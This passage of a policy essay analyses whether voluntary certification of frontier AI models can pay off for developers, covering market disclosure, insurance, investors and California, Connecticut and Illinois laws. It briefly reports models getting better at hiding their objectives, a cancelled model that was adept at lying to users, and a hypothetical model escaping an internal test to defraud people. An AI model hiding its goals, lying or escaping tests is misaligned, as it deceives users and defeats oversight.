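With the higher penalty from before, the bracket is 12 and the right side is still 11, so Calder needs a better than 91.7 percent chance of passing. A developer that expects a 95 percent chance will apply, but one that expects an 80 percent chance will not, even though it may well have the more dangerous model. A strict voluntary scheme can therefore lose the developers that most need checking.

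The certifier could attract them by passing everybody, but then the certificate would tell customers nothing. Customers would have no reason to pay for it, so *r* would fall. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a related worry about Amodei's proposed law. They argued that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. The same objection would apply to a voluntary certificate. A certificate is worth having only if some applicants fail and customers believe that those who passed are safer.

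If customers believe this, an uncertified model may look worse once its rivals have certificates. Suppose that a company loses an extra 5 in trust if it is the only one without a certificate, that the penalty is again the low 3, and that a model is certain to pass. If Brandt certifies, Calder compares 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 with 11, and certifies. If Brandt ships immediately, nobody has a certificate, so the extra loss disappears, and Calder compares 7 with 11 and ships. There are now two stable outcomes, in which either both companies certify or neither does, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do. A believable public commitment by one large developer could then persuade its rivals to certify without any new law, and a prominent refusal could lead them all to return to shipping immediately.

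## The case that customers, insurers and reputation reward certification

The payoff condition compares what a developer loses by waiting for a certificate with what the certificate brings in. The reward in the game between Calder and Brandt was an invented number. Supporters of voluntary certification think the real reward is large, or soon will be, because customers, insurers and investors lose money when a model they depend on misbehaves.

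Miles Brundage makes this argument in the most detail. He worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and has since founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that he expects large companies to require an audit before they let a model run critical processes. He also expects insurers to ask for one, both from businesses that rely heavily on AI and from developers, and said that "insurance moves fast." Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that investors also need to verify what developers promise. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

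Mark Zuckerberg also expects customers to favour trustworthy AI, but he concludes that labs can regulate themselves. In a post on 15 September 2026, quoted in Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he argued that trust and alignment will soon "differentiate agents and models". People won't use an agent that ignores their instructions, and a company whose system causes harm may have to pay for it. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any rival to wait. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise said that market pressure would hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

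Zuckerberg concluded that the industry needs no joint agreement, and he also supports independent evaluators. His premise that customers prefer trustworthy models explains why a careful developer might pay for an independent evaluation. If customers have that preference but can't tell which models are trustworthy, the developer with the safest model is losing sales that a believable certificate would win.

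Zuckerberg's own example is weaker than it looks because Meta makes its money from advertising, so a late model costs it far less than it would cost Anthropic, which sells almost nothing but its models. He had also written in an August essay that any policy slowing American releases by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead, as Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* points out. One company's choice to wait is different from a rule for every company, but it is hard to believe both that a month matters so much to the country and that developers will readily give up several months.

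Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, points to reputation as another incentive. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he argued that a company making a public commitment knows that backing out could bring public outrage and government action, but that this pressure works only while governments and the public keep paying attention.

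### The disclosure argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will often do so even if nobody requires it, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

Suppose a third developer, Ashby, joins Calder and Brandt, and all three sell equally capable models. A business would pay 100 for a model that never failed. It expects failures, such as leaked data or deleted files, to cost it 10 with Ashby's model, 30 with Calder's and 80 with Brandt's. The models are therefore worth 90, 70 and 20. Customers know these three values but not which developer's model has which value, so they pay the average, 60, for any of them.

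If a free and reliable certificate proves that Ashby's model is worth 90, Ashby gains 30. Customers then know that the two remaining models are worth 70 and 20, and they pay the average of 45 for either. Calder, which was content with 60, now gains 25 by getting certified as well. That leaves only Brandt, and customers will pay it no more than 20 because they can infer its model's value from the missing certificate.

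Each time a developer gets a certificate, developers without one are at a greater commercial disadvantage. This pressure involves no law and doesn't require any developer to care about safety.

The result changes once certification costs money. At a cost of 27, which includes the auditor's fee and the sales lost during the wait, Ashby keeps 63, more than the 60 it would get if all three developers stayed silent. Calder would keep only 43, so it stays silent alongside Brandt and gets 45. The safest developer therefore gets certified, the middle one doesn't, and Brandt sells its model for 45, more than twice its worth. Both Ashby and Calder would certify at any cost below 25, and nobody would above 30. A quicker check therefore saves developers money and can also lead less safe developers to certify.

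### Where the argument fails for frontier models

Customers can infer something from a missing certificate only if they know that one was available. No current scheme certifies frontier models, so buyers learn nothing from the absence of a certificate. The closest test case came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) called this a first for a major model. If the disclosure argument held, customers would have assumed the worst. But the criticism that Fladgate reported came from people who want compulsory testing, and the pressure fell on the British government to give its institute a legal basis. This is only one case, and the institute's tests don't result in a certificate.

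The argument also depends on sellers knowing the quality of what they sell. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also said models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". A developer without a certificate may therefore be unaware of a danger rather than hiding it. If customers forgive ignorance, developers also have a reason not to look for dangers.

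But the most serious failure occurs when the harm falls on people other than the customer. In the example, the customer bears every loss. Suppose instead that nine tenths of the harm falls on strangers, such as companies that a criminal attacks with the model's help. The customer's expected losses drop to 1, 3 and 8, so the three models are worth 99, 97 and 92 to the people paying for them. Ashby now gains 3 from a certificate instead of 30, and Calder gains 2.5 instead of 25. No developer would buy a certificate that costs 4, even though the total harm is the same.

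Safeguards can even lower a model's value to customers. If Ashby's strict filters also refuse enough legitimate requests to cost each customer 5, its model is worth 94 to them, slightly less than the average of the three. Ashby would then do better not to disclose how safe its model is, even though it is the safest developer.

The share of the harm that falls on customers depends on the kind of failure. A business whose AI agent deletes its own files bears most of the loss. If somebody uses a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Market rewards should therefore be strongest for reliability and security, and weakest for the dangers that led people to propose certifying frontier models. The evidence from each group of buyers and backers mostly fits this prediction.

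### Certificates that business customers ask for

Companies do pay for AI certificates, though so far mainly for products. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Lovable, a platform on which mostly non-technical people build software, became the first coding agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. The standard has 51 requirements, on matters such as how an agent stores passwords and when a human must approve its actions. Each requirement calls for a written policy, a technical measure, a working procedure and attack tests by outsiders every three months. Stan thought Lovable was obviously aiming at procurement departments,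 which decide whether a company may use its product at all.

The older market certificate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, against which accredited bodies certify companies. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1, which covers the agent, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management around it. Neither would settle whether Calder should release Calder-4, since a company with orderly procedures can still release a dangerous model. And because AIUC-1 doesn't define an agent, the vendor decides what the audit covers. Zeltser tells buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions were audited, since the certificate may not apply to the ones they use.

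Demand for certification may still be low. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get an AIUC-1 certificate would be customers asking for one, and then gives reasons to get it even if they don't. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write frontier audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence, which suggests that this is not yet routine.

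Product makers that need certification could still put pressure on frontier developers, because they will prefer models that make it easier for their agents to pass. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, already uses ease of certification as a selling point. It says that agents built on its platform are up to 75 percent of the way to AIUC-1 certification, and that one customer's agent, which answers property inquiries, was certified in four weeks. If Calder offered its customers the same head start, it would have a commercial reason to reduce invented answers and to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent, but it would gain very little by making the model less useful to a bomb maker.

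A few very large customers could demand more. Two clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If they are equally large, each would spend about $6.7 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. If one of them moved a tenth of that to a certified rival, Anthropic would lose about $0.7 billion, roughly the milder estimate of what a one-month delay would cost. So one determined customer could, in principle, make certification financially worthwhile.

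If no equally capable rival has a certificate, a customer can't punish Anthropic for lacking one without hurting itself. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its clients' operations that switching is almost impossible. The more it succeeds, the less leverage those clients have. The two largest clients are also unusual buyers. According to The New Republic, most observers believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft, which both have AI businesses of their own.

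### Insurance that depends on a certificate

Insurance is the strongest example of a benefit that depends on certification. ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy for AI voice agents backed by AIUC-1. The company says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to qualify, and that insurers used the results to assess the risk. Lovable's certificate also comes with cover for its customers through Lloyd's of London, but neither policy insures the release of a frontier model.

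AIUC told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps". An insurer that will pay for a failure has a reason to find out how likely it is, and can charge more or refuse cover if the risk looks too high. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* says specialist insurers want evidence such as test procedures, monitoring and audit trails, not just assurances. A good audit would supply much of this evidence.

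AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which gives it an obvious interest in certifying many agents. According to Zeltser, its founders answer that they would lose money by certifying a bad agent. That risk is a real constraint that an ordinary auditor doesn't face, but it applies only to losses the policy covers, up to the policy's limit.

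Insurance hasn't yet created much demand for certificates among most businesses, partly because they may already have cover without one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, says that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Rosanes summarises the findings in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A business that believes its existing policy covers AI agents has no reason to buy a certificate to get another policy.

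Insurers have begun to close this gap. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed policy wording that excludes AI, and American regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use a standard form to exclude several kinds of harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects businesses to buy back the coverage they lose, and insurers might then require a certificate before selling it.

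That second step doesn't follow automatically. The same report describes exclusions as a market exit, because an insurer that stops covering AI also stops learning about its risks. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions. On 3 December 2026, the law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* that cyber insurers had not yet widely adopted AI exclusions that would affect a business attacked by somebody else's agent. The victim might therefore recover its losses, while the company that built the agent might not be covered by its own policy.

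PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry see the warnings about silent cover as part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC does stand to gain, and it also helps fund Brundage's institute, so the best-known advocates of insurance-driven audits are not independent of one another.

Insurers have a deeper problem with frontier models, because one model's failure can cause losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses instead run on Calder-4 and fail whenever it does, the average is still $10 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion, which it can't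 cover from that year's premiums. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, exclusions and similar terms, found that this reliance on a few models was the clearest new problem for insurers.

Catastrophes are harder to insure. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes cover in the billions for ordinary agent risk as achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests special arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A mutual could make certification a condition of membership, and members would have good reason to inspect each other because they would share the losses. This is still a proposal, and until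 something like it exists, no insurer can offer Calder a discount for making a catastrophe less likely, because none sells the cover.

### Investors and staff

Investors could reward certification by paying more for a certified company's shares. Rolfes treats rogue models as "a real investment risk" that could hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs or lost trust. He told Lauricella that investors should look for disclosures about safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. This gives developers some reason to have their claims checked. But in the same answer, he advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. A shareholder may want proof that a model is safe and still dislike a delay in its release.

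It isn't yet possible to tell from prices which concern matters more. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, and Yeni Şafak attributed the weaker sentiment to slower growth, cheaper competitors and fixed costs. It mentioned safety mainly as something that might hold the company back.

A prospectus is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing told everyone else little about the risks to them, and called for a second prospectus that would. The problem is the same as with customers. If an accident damages the company, shareholders lose only what the company loses, while the victims may lose much more.

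Staff are in a different position because they often know more than any outside auditor could tell them. A certificate might still help recruits, who can't see inside the company, and a refused certificate would give worried employees a public fact to point to. Some employees evidently want this, as The Decoder reports that staff at leading AI companies have donated to AVERI. It quotes Brundage describing these donors as people "who know where the bodies are buried".

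Google's experience suggests that staff pressure can change a company's policy, but the change may not last. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project called Maven, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, it later took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, fired employees who protested, and in 2025 dropped the promise, citing competition and geopolitics. ETV Bharat reports that researchers have also left AI companies because they feared for humanity's survival. No published evidence links such departures, or recruits' choices of employer, to whether a developer accepts outside audits.

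### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the most prominent recent case of a developer accepting a commercial loss over a safety limit. The company did not agree to every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

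In this case the Pentagon, a very large customer, used its purchasing power against a safeguard. Brundage's hope that governments will demand audits when they buy AI assumes that they want more caution than the developer would otherwise offer, but the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, after the dispute had begun, so commercial customers probably didn't leave in large numbers. Other customers might have rewarded Anthropic for its stand, but new models and new uses could explain all of the growth. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says that customers may delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

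The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not whether to release it, and it did not involve a certificate. But it shows that a reputation for caution can attract some buyers and put off others. A certifier could change this a little. If an outside body had written the limit on autonomous weapons and every major developer had accepted it, the government would have found it harder to replace Anthropic with a more compliant supplier.

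### What buyers pay for

Much of the recent evidence suggests that buyers choose models on price and capability. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut its prices by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar. Price is also the most likely reason open models came to handle most of the text traffic on Vercel.

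Anthropic's weak third quarter is consistent with this. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to model quality, since customers disliked several versions of Opus and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI impressed them. He also mentions problems with how Fable retains data, and possibly the season. Data retention is a matter of trust, but it concerns customers' own information, so they have a clear reason to care about it.

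Most of the spending on Vercel still went to Anthropic, so the shift there weakens the case for certification less than it first appears to. Those customers may have paid more because Claude was better at the work, because they trusted it, or both. Traffic figures also exaggerate the shift, since a developer can send millions of cheap, routine requests to an open model and use an expensive one for the few that matter. If certificates come to influence purchases, they will probably do so first among these high-paying customers. Someone who wants the cheapest model that can sort emails would pay almost nothing extra for a certified one.

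### Releases that these rewards could change

Market rewards seem most likely to lead developers to add safeguards, particularly against failures that hurt the customer. Calder might improve its defences against prompt injection, or give businesses better records of what an agent did, because these help win contracts and insurance. It could do much of this work before the planned launch date. The AIUC-1 cases support this prediction, but they come from companies selling products, and how frontier developers would respond is still a guess.

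A limited release is also plausible. Calder could sell an uncertified model to customers willing to test it and wait for a certificate before offering it to hospitals or banks. The delay would then affect only sales to cautious buyers, many of whom would have spent the month on their own checks anyway.

Developers may even withhold a model if customers would notice its flaws. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed it was adept at lying to users, according to Fladgate. Businesses have little use for an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that developers have their own reasons to be careful. It is weaker support for certification, because OpenAI based its decision on its own tests.

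The hard case is a model that serves its customers well but endangers other people. Suppose Calder-4 writes excellent software, obeys instructions and keeps data private, but also gives a skilled criminal substantial help with attacks on power stations. Most customers would still want it. Their insurers would worry mainly about the customers' own losses, and investors would focus on sales. Calder might still hold the model back out of conscience, or for fear of what the government would do after an attack, but customer demand would give it a commercial reason to release the model.

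These rewards have even less effect on internal deployment. There are no buyers to reassure about a model that Calder uses only for its own research, and a product certificate such as AIUC-1 wouldn't cover it. Only a company-wide certificate could, and for customers to reward that coverage, they would have to care about what Calder does with models they may never be able to buy.

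## The case for voluntary certification backed by law

Customers will pay little to protect strangers, but a court can make a developer compensate strangers who get hurt. Supporters of a middle position want to use the law in this way while keeping certification voluntary. A developer that declined certification would lose legal protection or bring a compulsory scheme closer. The law would then supply the reward or penalty that the payoff condition requires and the market doesn't provide.

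### A certificate in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private certifiers, set out a detailed version of this bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license private bodies with technical and legal credibility and demonstrated independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, and a developer could choose one of these bodies or none. The chosen body would certify the developer if it met the standards, and would audit it once a year. In return, the developer would gain a safe harbour from tort claims (victims' lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models.

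Suppose a criminal uses Calder-4 to break into a hospital's computers. If Calder has no certificate, the hospital can sue it for failing to take reasonable care, and a jury may have to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model. If Calder has one, the hospital can sue only the criminal. Calder would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would stay liable for harm from its own use of the model, for example if Calder-4 escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

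Ball's main reason for limiting liability is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company for a scam carried out by phone. He also argues that intelligence is so general that it's hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen. He adds that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims.

The comparison with the phone company only partly supports an optional scheme. As Ball acknowledges, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the United States, so they accept compulsory rules in return. The hospital also loses its best chance of compensation, since few criminals could pay for the damage. Ball mentions the federal vaccine injury programme, which delivers an estimated 85 percent of its payments to victims, but his outline has no comparable fund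 for victims of AI misuse.

### What the protection is worth to a developer

The payoff condition needs a small change here. Let *s* be the share of Calder's expected liability that a certificate removes, and let *qL* be what Calder expects to pay in damages without one. Calder gains by certifying when

*r* + *s* × *qL* > *dV* + *k*.

With the earlier numbers, the reward *r* is 4 and the right side is 11, so the legal protection must be worth more than 7. A full safe harbour (*s* = 1) is enough if Calder expects to pay more than 7 in damages. If the certificate removes only half the liability, the expected damages must exceed 14.

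A safe harbour's appeal to developers depends on the lawsuits it prevents. Ball thinks courts are badly suited to governing frontier AI, yet his scheme relies on developers fearing them. If judges ruled that developers are not liable for their customers' misuse, the certificate would lose its main benefit.

Uncertainty makes the protection more valuable. A 1 percent chance of having to pay 300 costs Calder only 3 on average, but 300 is three times the value of the whole market in the example, so Calder might pay much more than 3 to avoid that risk. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would cost victims 10,000 and Calder could pay only 300, the safe harbour saves it only 300. The incentive is therefore smallest, relative to the harm, for the worst disasters.

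Ball would certify companies instead of models, because developers change their models too often. This makes his certificate much cheaper to obtain. Calder could launch Calder-4 in March and have its annual audit in June, so *dV*, the sales lost by waiting, would be close to zero. The right side of the condition would then fall from 11 to about 1, and even weak legal protection might persuade Calder to join.

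But Calder would give up little for the certificate, because it would not have to change its launch date. The certificate could change a release only if the certifier's standards included a rule about releases, such as a requirement that filters hold 99 times in 100 before any launch, and if the certifier was willing to withdraw Calder's protection when Calder broke that rule. Ball leaves the content of the standards to the certifiers.

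### Preventing a race to the most lenient certifier

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they keep costs down and try different methods. Some could specialise in start-ups or in open models. He took much of this from "Regulatory Markets" (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their version requires every developer to choose a regulator, but Ball made the choice optional so that his system would compete with ordinary liability.

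Competition among certifiers also lets a developer choose the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a certifier was negligent, for example because it ignored violations, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that used that certifier loses its protection. If Calder and Brandt both use a lenient certifier and Brandt's model causes a disaster, Calder could lose its protection too. Calder therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

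Suppose a strict certifier would cost Calder 3 more each year than a lenient one, and losing its protection would cost it 20. Calder then prefers the lenient certifier as long as it thinks the chance of revocation is below 15 percent a year.

Developers might reasonably expect the chance to be lower than that. There are so few frontier developers that a popular certifier could cover most of them, and revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. He doesn't say how soon a developer could move to another certifier. If it could move within a week, its loss from going unprotected would be far less than 20.

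### California's laws as signed

California's SB 813 at first resembled Ball's bargain. In March 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. Another draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety.

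The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits the immunity, the presumption and the commission. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and any changes to its funding, but it need not report its findings about any particular model.

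The only legal benefit left is one sentence about lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer could show a jury its audit, though a judge might well have allowed that anyway. The sentence also covers audits that the developer did not pass. A victim's lawyer could presumably use a bad audit as evidence that the developer knew about a danger, so *s* might even be negative for a developer that expects a poor result.

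This history explains why accounts of the law differ so much. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* said SB 813 had failed, which is true of its liability shield but not of the bill itself. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a landmark law and a voluntary framework.

Newsom signed a companion bill about auditors on the same day. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the audited company in the matters under review. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year after it. Accountants who follow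 their own profession's rules are exempt from several of these requirements.

An auditor must state in its report what the audit left out and where it lacked access, which would help a reader judge how far to trust a clean result. However, the law requires the auditor to give this report to the company, not to the public. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If a private certifier tested whether Calder-4 was too dangerous to release, and no California law required such a test, the work could fall outside AB 1405. Registration is also weaker than accreditation, since an auditor registers mainly by paying a fee and supplying information about itself. Designation as an IVO is closer to accreditation because it requires evidence of expertise.

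### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut kept more of the legal benefit. Its pilot is part of House Bill 5222, now titled *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs over several years, and their certificates would help companies in court but not shield them completely. In the terms used above, *s* is between 0 and 1.

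The pilot seems to be designed for AI products in general more than for frontier releases. Fathom, which supports the pilot, describes it as a voluntary framework in which IVOs would assess whether products meet safety standards set by the state. The first version, in an earlier bill, covered compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). A certificate of that kind might help a company that sells hiring software, but it would be of little use to a court deciding whether Calder should have released a model that can attack power stations.

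Both states have created certifiers, or begun to, before giving developers much reason to use them. California's lawmakers evidently found it easier to approve auditors than to limit victims' right to sue. To strengthen the incentive later, they could add a presumption of reasonable care to SB 813 without rewriting the rest.

### Voluntary at first and mandatory later

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would give it their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, though the scheme could later become mandatory. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of his proposal.

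A voluntary first stage has practical advantages. The body could hire staff, find out which tests work and correct bad rules before anyone faced a penalty for breaking them. Developers would also learn how long a review takes. If reviewers turned out to need only a week, a law based on that experience would burden developers much less than one based on a guess of a month. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer might hand over a model two days before launch and still claim to have taken part.

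The scheme's effect on a reluctant developer depends on what would trigger the second stage. Lawmakers could set a date, or wait for a serious accident, a dangerous capability or a large developer's refusal to take part. A date is the easiest to verify. An accident would create the political will, but only after people had been harmed. A capability trigger would need reliable tests and someone with authority to interpret them.

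Using a refusal as the trigger for compulsory certification can backfire, though it sounds like the most promising trigger because it seems to give developers a reason to cooperate. In the game between Calder and Brandt, each gets 53 when both certify, but Calder gets 57 if it ships early while Brandt waits. If Congress responds by making certification compulsory on the same terms, both companies certify from then on and each gets 53 again, so Calder has gained 4 by shipping early and loses nothing afterwards.

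The threat works only if the compulsory scheme would be worse for Calder than the voluntary one. Suppose complying with the law costs 8 a round instead of 1. Calder would get 46 in every later round instead of 53, losing 7 each time in return for a single gain of 4. An extra penalty for the company that stopped cooperating would have the same effect without burdening Brandt, which had cooperated. A credible second stage therefore needs more than a promise to write the voluntary rules into law.

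Many people could block it. Congress would have to pass a law, or a president would have to find existing powers broad enough, and a later president could reverse the decision to use them. Developers outside the scheme would lobby against it, and those inside might prefer to keep rules they helped write. The founders of the Standards Authority have already failed once to get federal oversight for it.

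Congress could avoid a second political fight by passing both stages at once. The second stage would take effect automatically, either on a set date or when an independent official certified that a condition had been met, unless Congress acted again to stop it. The White House Accord sets no such date or condition.

### Enforcing promises that developers made freely

The government could also let developers choose whether to make public promises, but punish those that break them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already act against deceptive business practices. Under its longstanding policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

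If Calder told customers that an independent auditor tests every model before release, and then secretly released Calder-4 untested, the FTC would have a plausible case against it. The existing pledges lack a way to punish companies that break them, and the FTC would provide part of this. In the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, voluntary commitments worked because somebody could punish a company that broke one.

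A promise to "take safety seriously" would be much harder to enforce, because almost any conduct is consistent with it. Even if Calder promised "independent testing", it could say that a two-day test by a friendly consultant was independent, and that it had never promised to wait for the result. An enforceable pledge would have to specify the tester or the qualifications it needs, which models are covered, when they are tested and what happens if one fails.

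Calder could also withdraw the promise before the launch. Consumer protection law punishes companies for misleading people, and a company that openly changes its policy may not have misled anyone. Customers who had already paid for a year's service because of the promise might have a complaint, but new customers would know it had been withdrawn.

The law's focus on customers is also a problem. The FTC presumes that a clear, express claim matters to customers, but Calder could try to show that its customers bought the model for its price and coding ability and ignored the safety promise. That argument would be most believable for dangers to other people, such as biological weapons, where customer demand for certification is already weakest.

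The FTC's case against Facebook shows how slow the process can be. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking promises about privacy. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order not to mislead users again. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. That fine was large enough to get attention, but it came eight years after the first accusation, and a frontier developer's lead lasts a few months. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so *qL* may be small for a developer with a clean record.

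Enforcement may even discourage developers from making good promises. A developer that says nothing about audits can't be accused of lying about them, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less or use vaguer words.

Some state laws deal with part of this problem. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to DLA Piper (2026). If Calder promises in its framework to have an outside body test each model before release, it is legally bound to do so, whether or not any customer relied on the promise. But Calder writes the framework, so it can leave the promise out.

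### Compulsory audits and the power to block a release

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to DLA Piper. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws on frontier developers, which require disclosure but no audit.

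A compulsory audit covers developers that would avoid voluntary certification because they expect to fail. It also removes most of the advantage of going first, because Calder's large rivals must pay for audits too. But it may not affect a launch, because an annual audit can take place months after a model comes out and may hold Calder only to a framework Calder wrote. A voluntary certificate with a strict outside standard could restrain a release more than a compulsory audit with a lenient one.

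Federal proposals vary in the same way. According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. It would keep Ball's structure but make participation compulsory. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 and Australia's plan of November 2026 also include compulsory checks. Amodei's proposed law would add a compulsory wait before developers use new models in AI research. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring a licence.

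Under a licence, Calder can't legally ship without approval, so the payoff condition no longer decides whether it gets checked. But the regulator must then correctly judge which models to stop. An optional certificate lets a developer ignore a certifier's mistake, at a price. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether one trusts the certifier or the developer more, and on how bad the harm would be if the developer were wrong. For a flaw that annoys customers, a price is probably enough. Relying on a price is much harder to defend for a model that could help kill thousands of people, because no later payment would undo the harm.

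### The advantage to large developers

People with different politics object that certification would favour incumbents or postpone real law. They include David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

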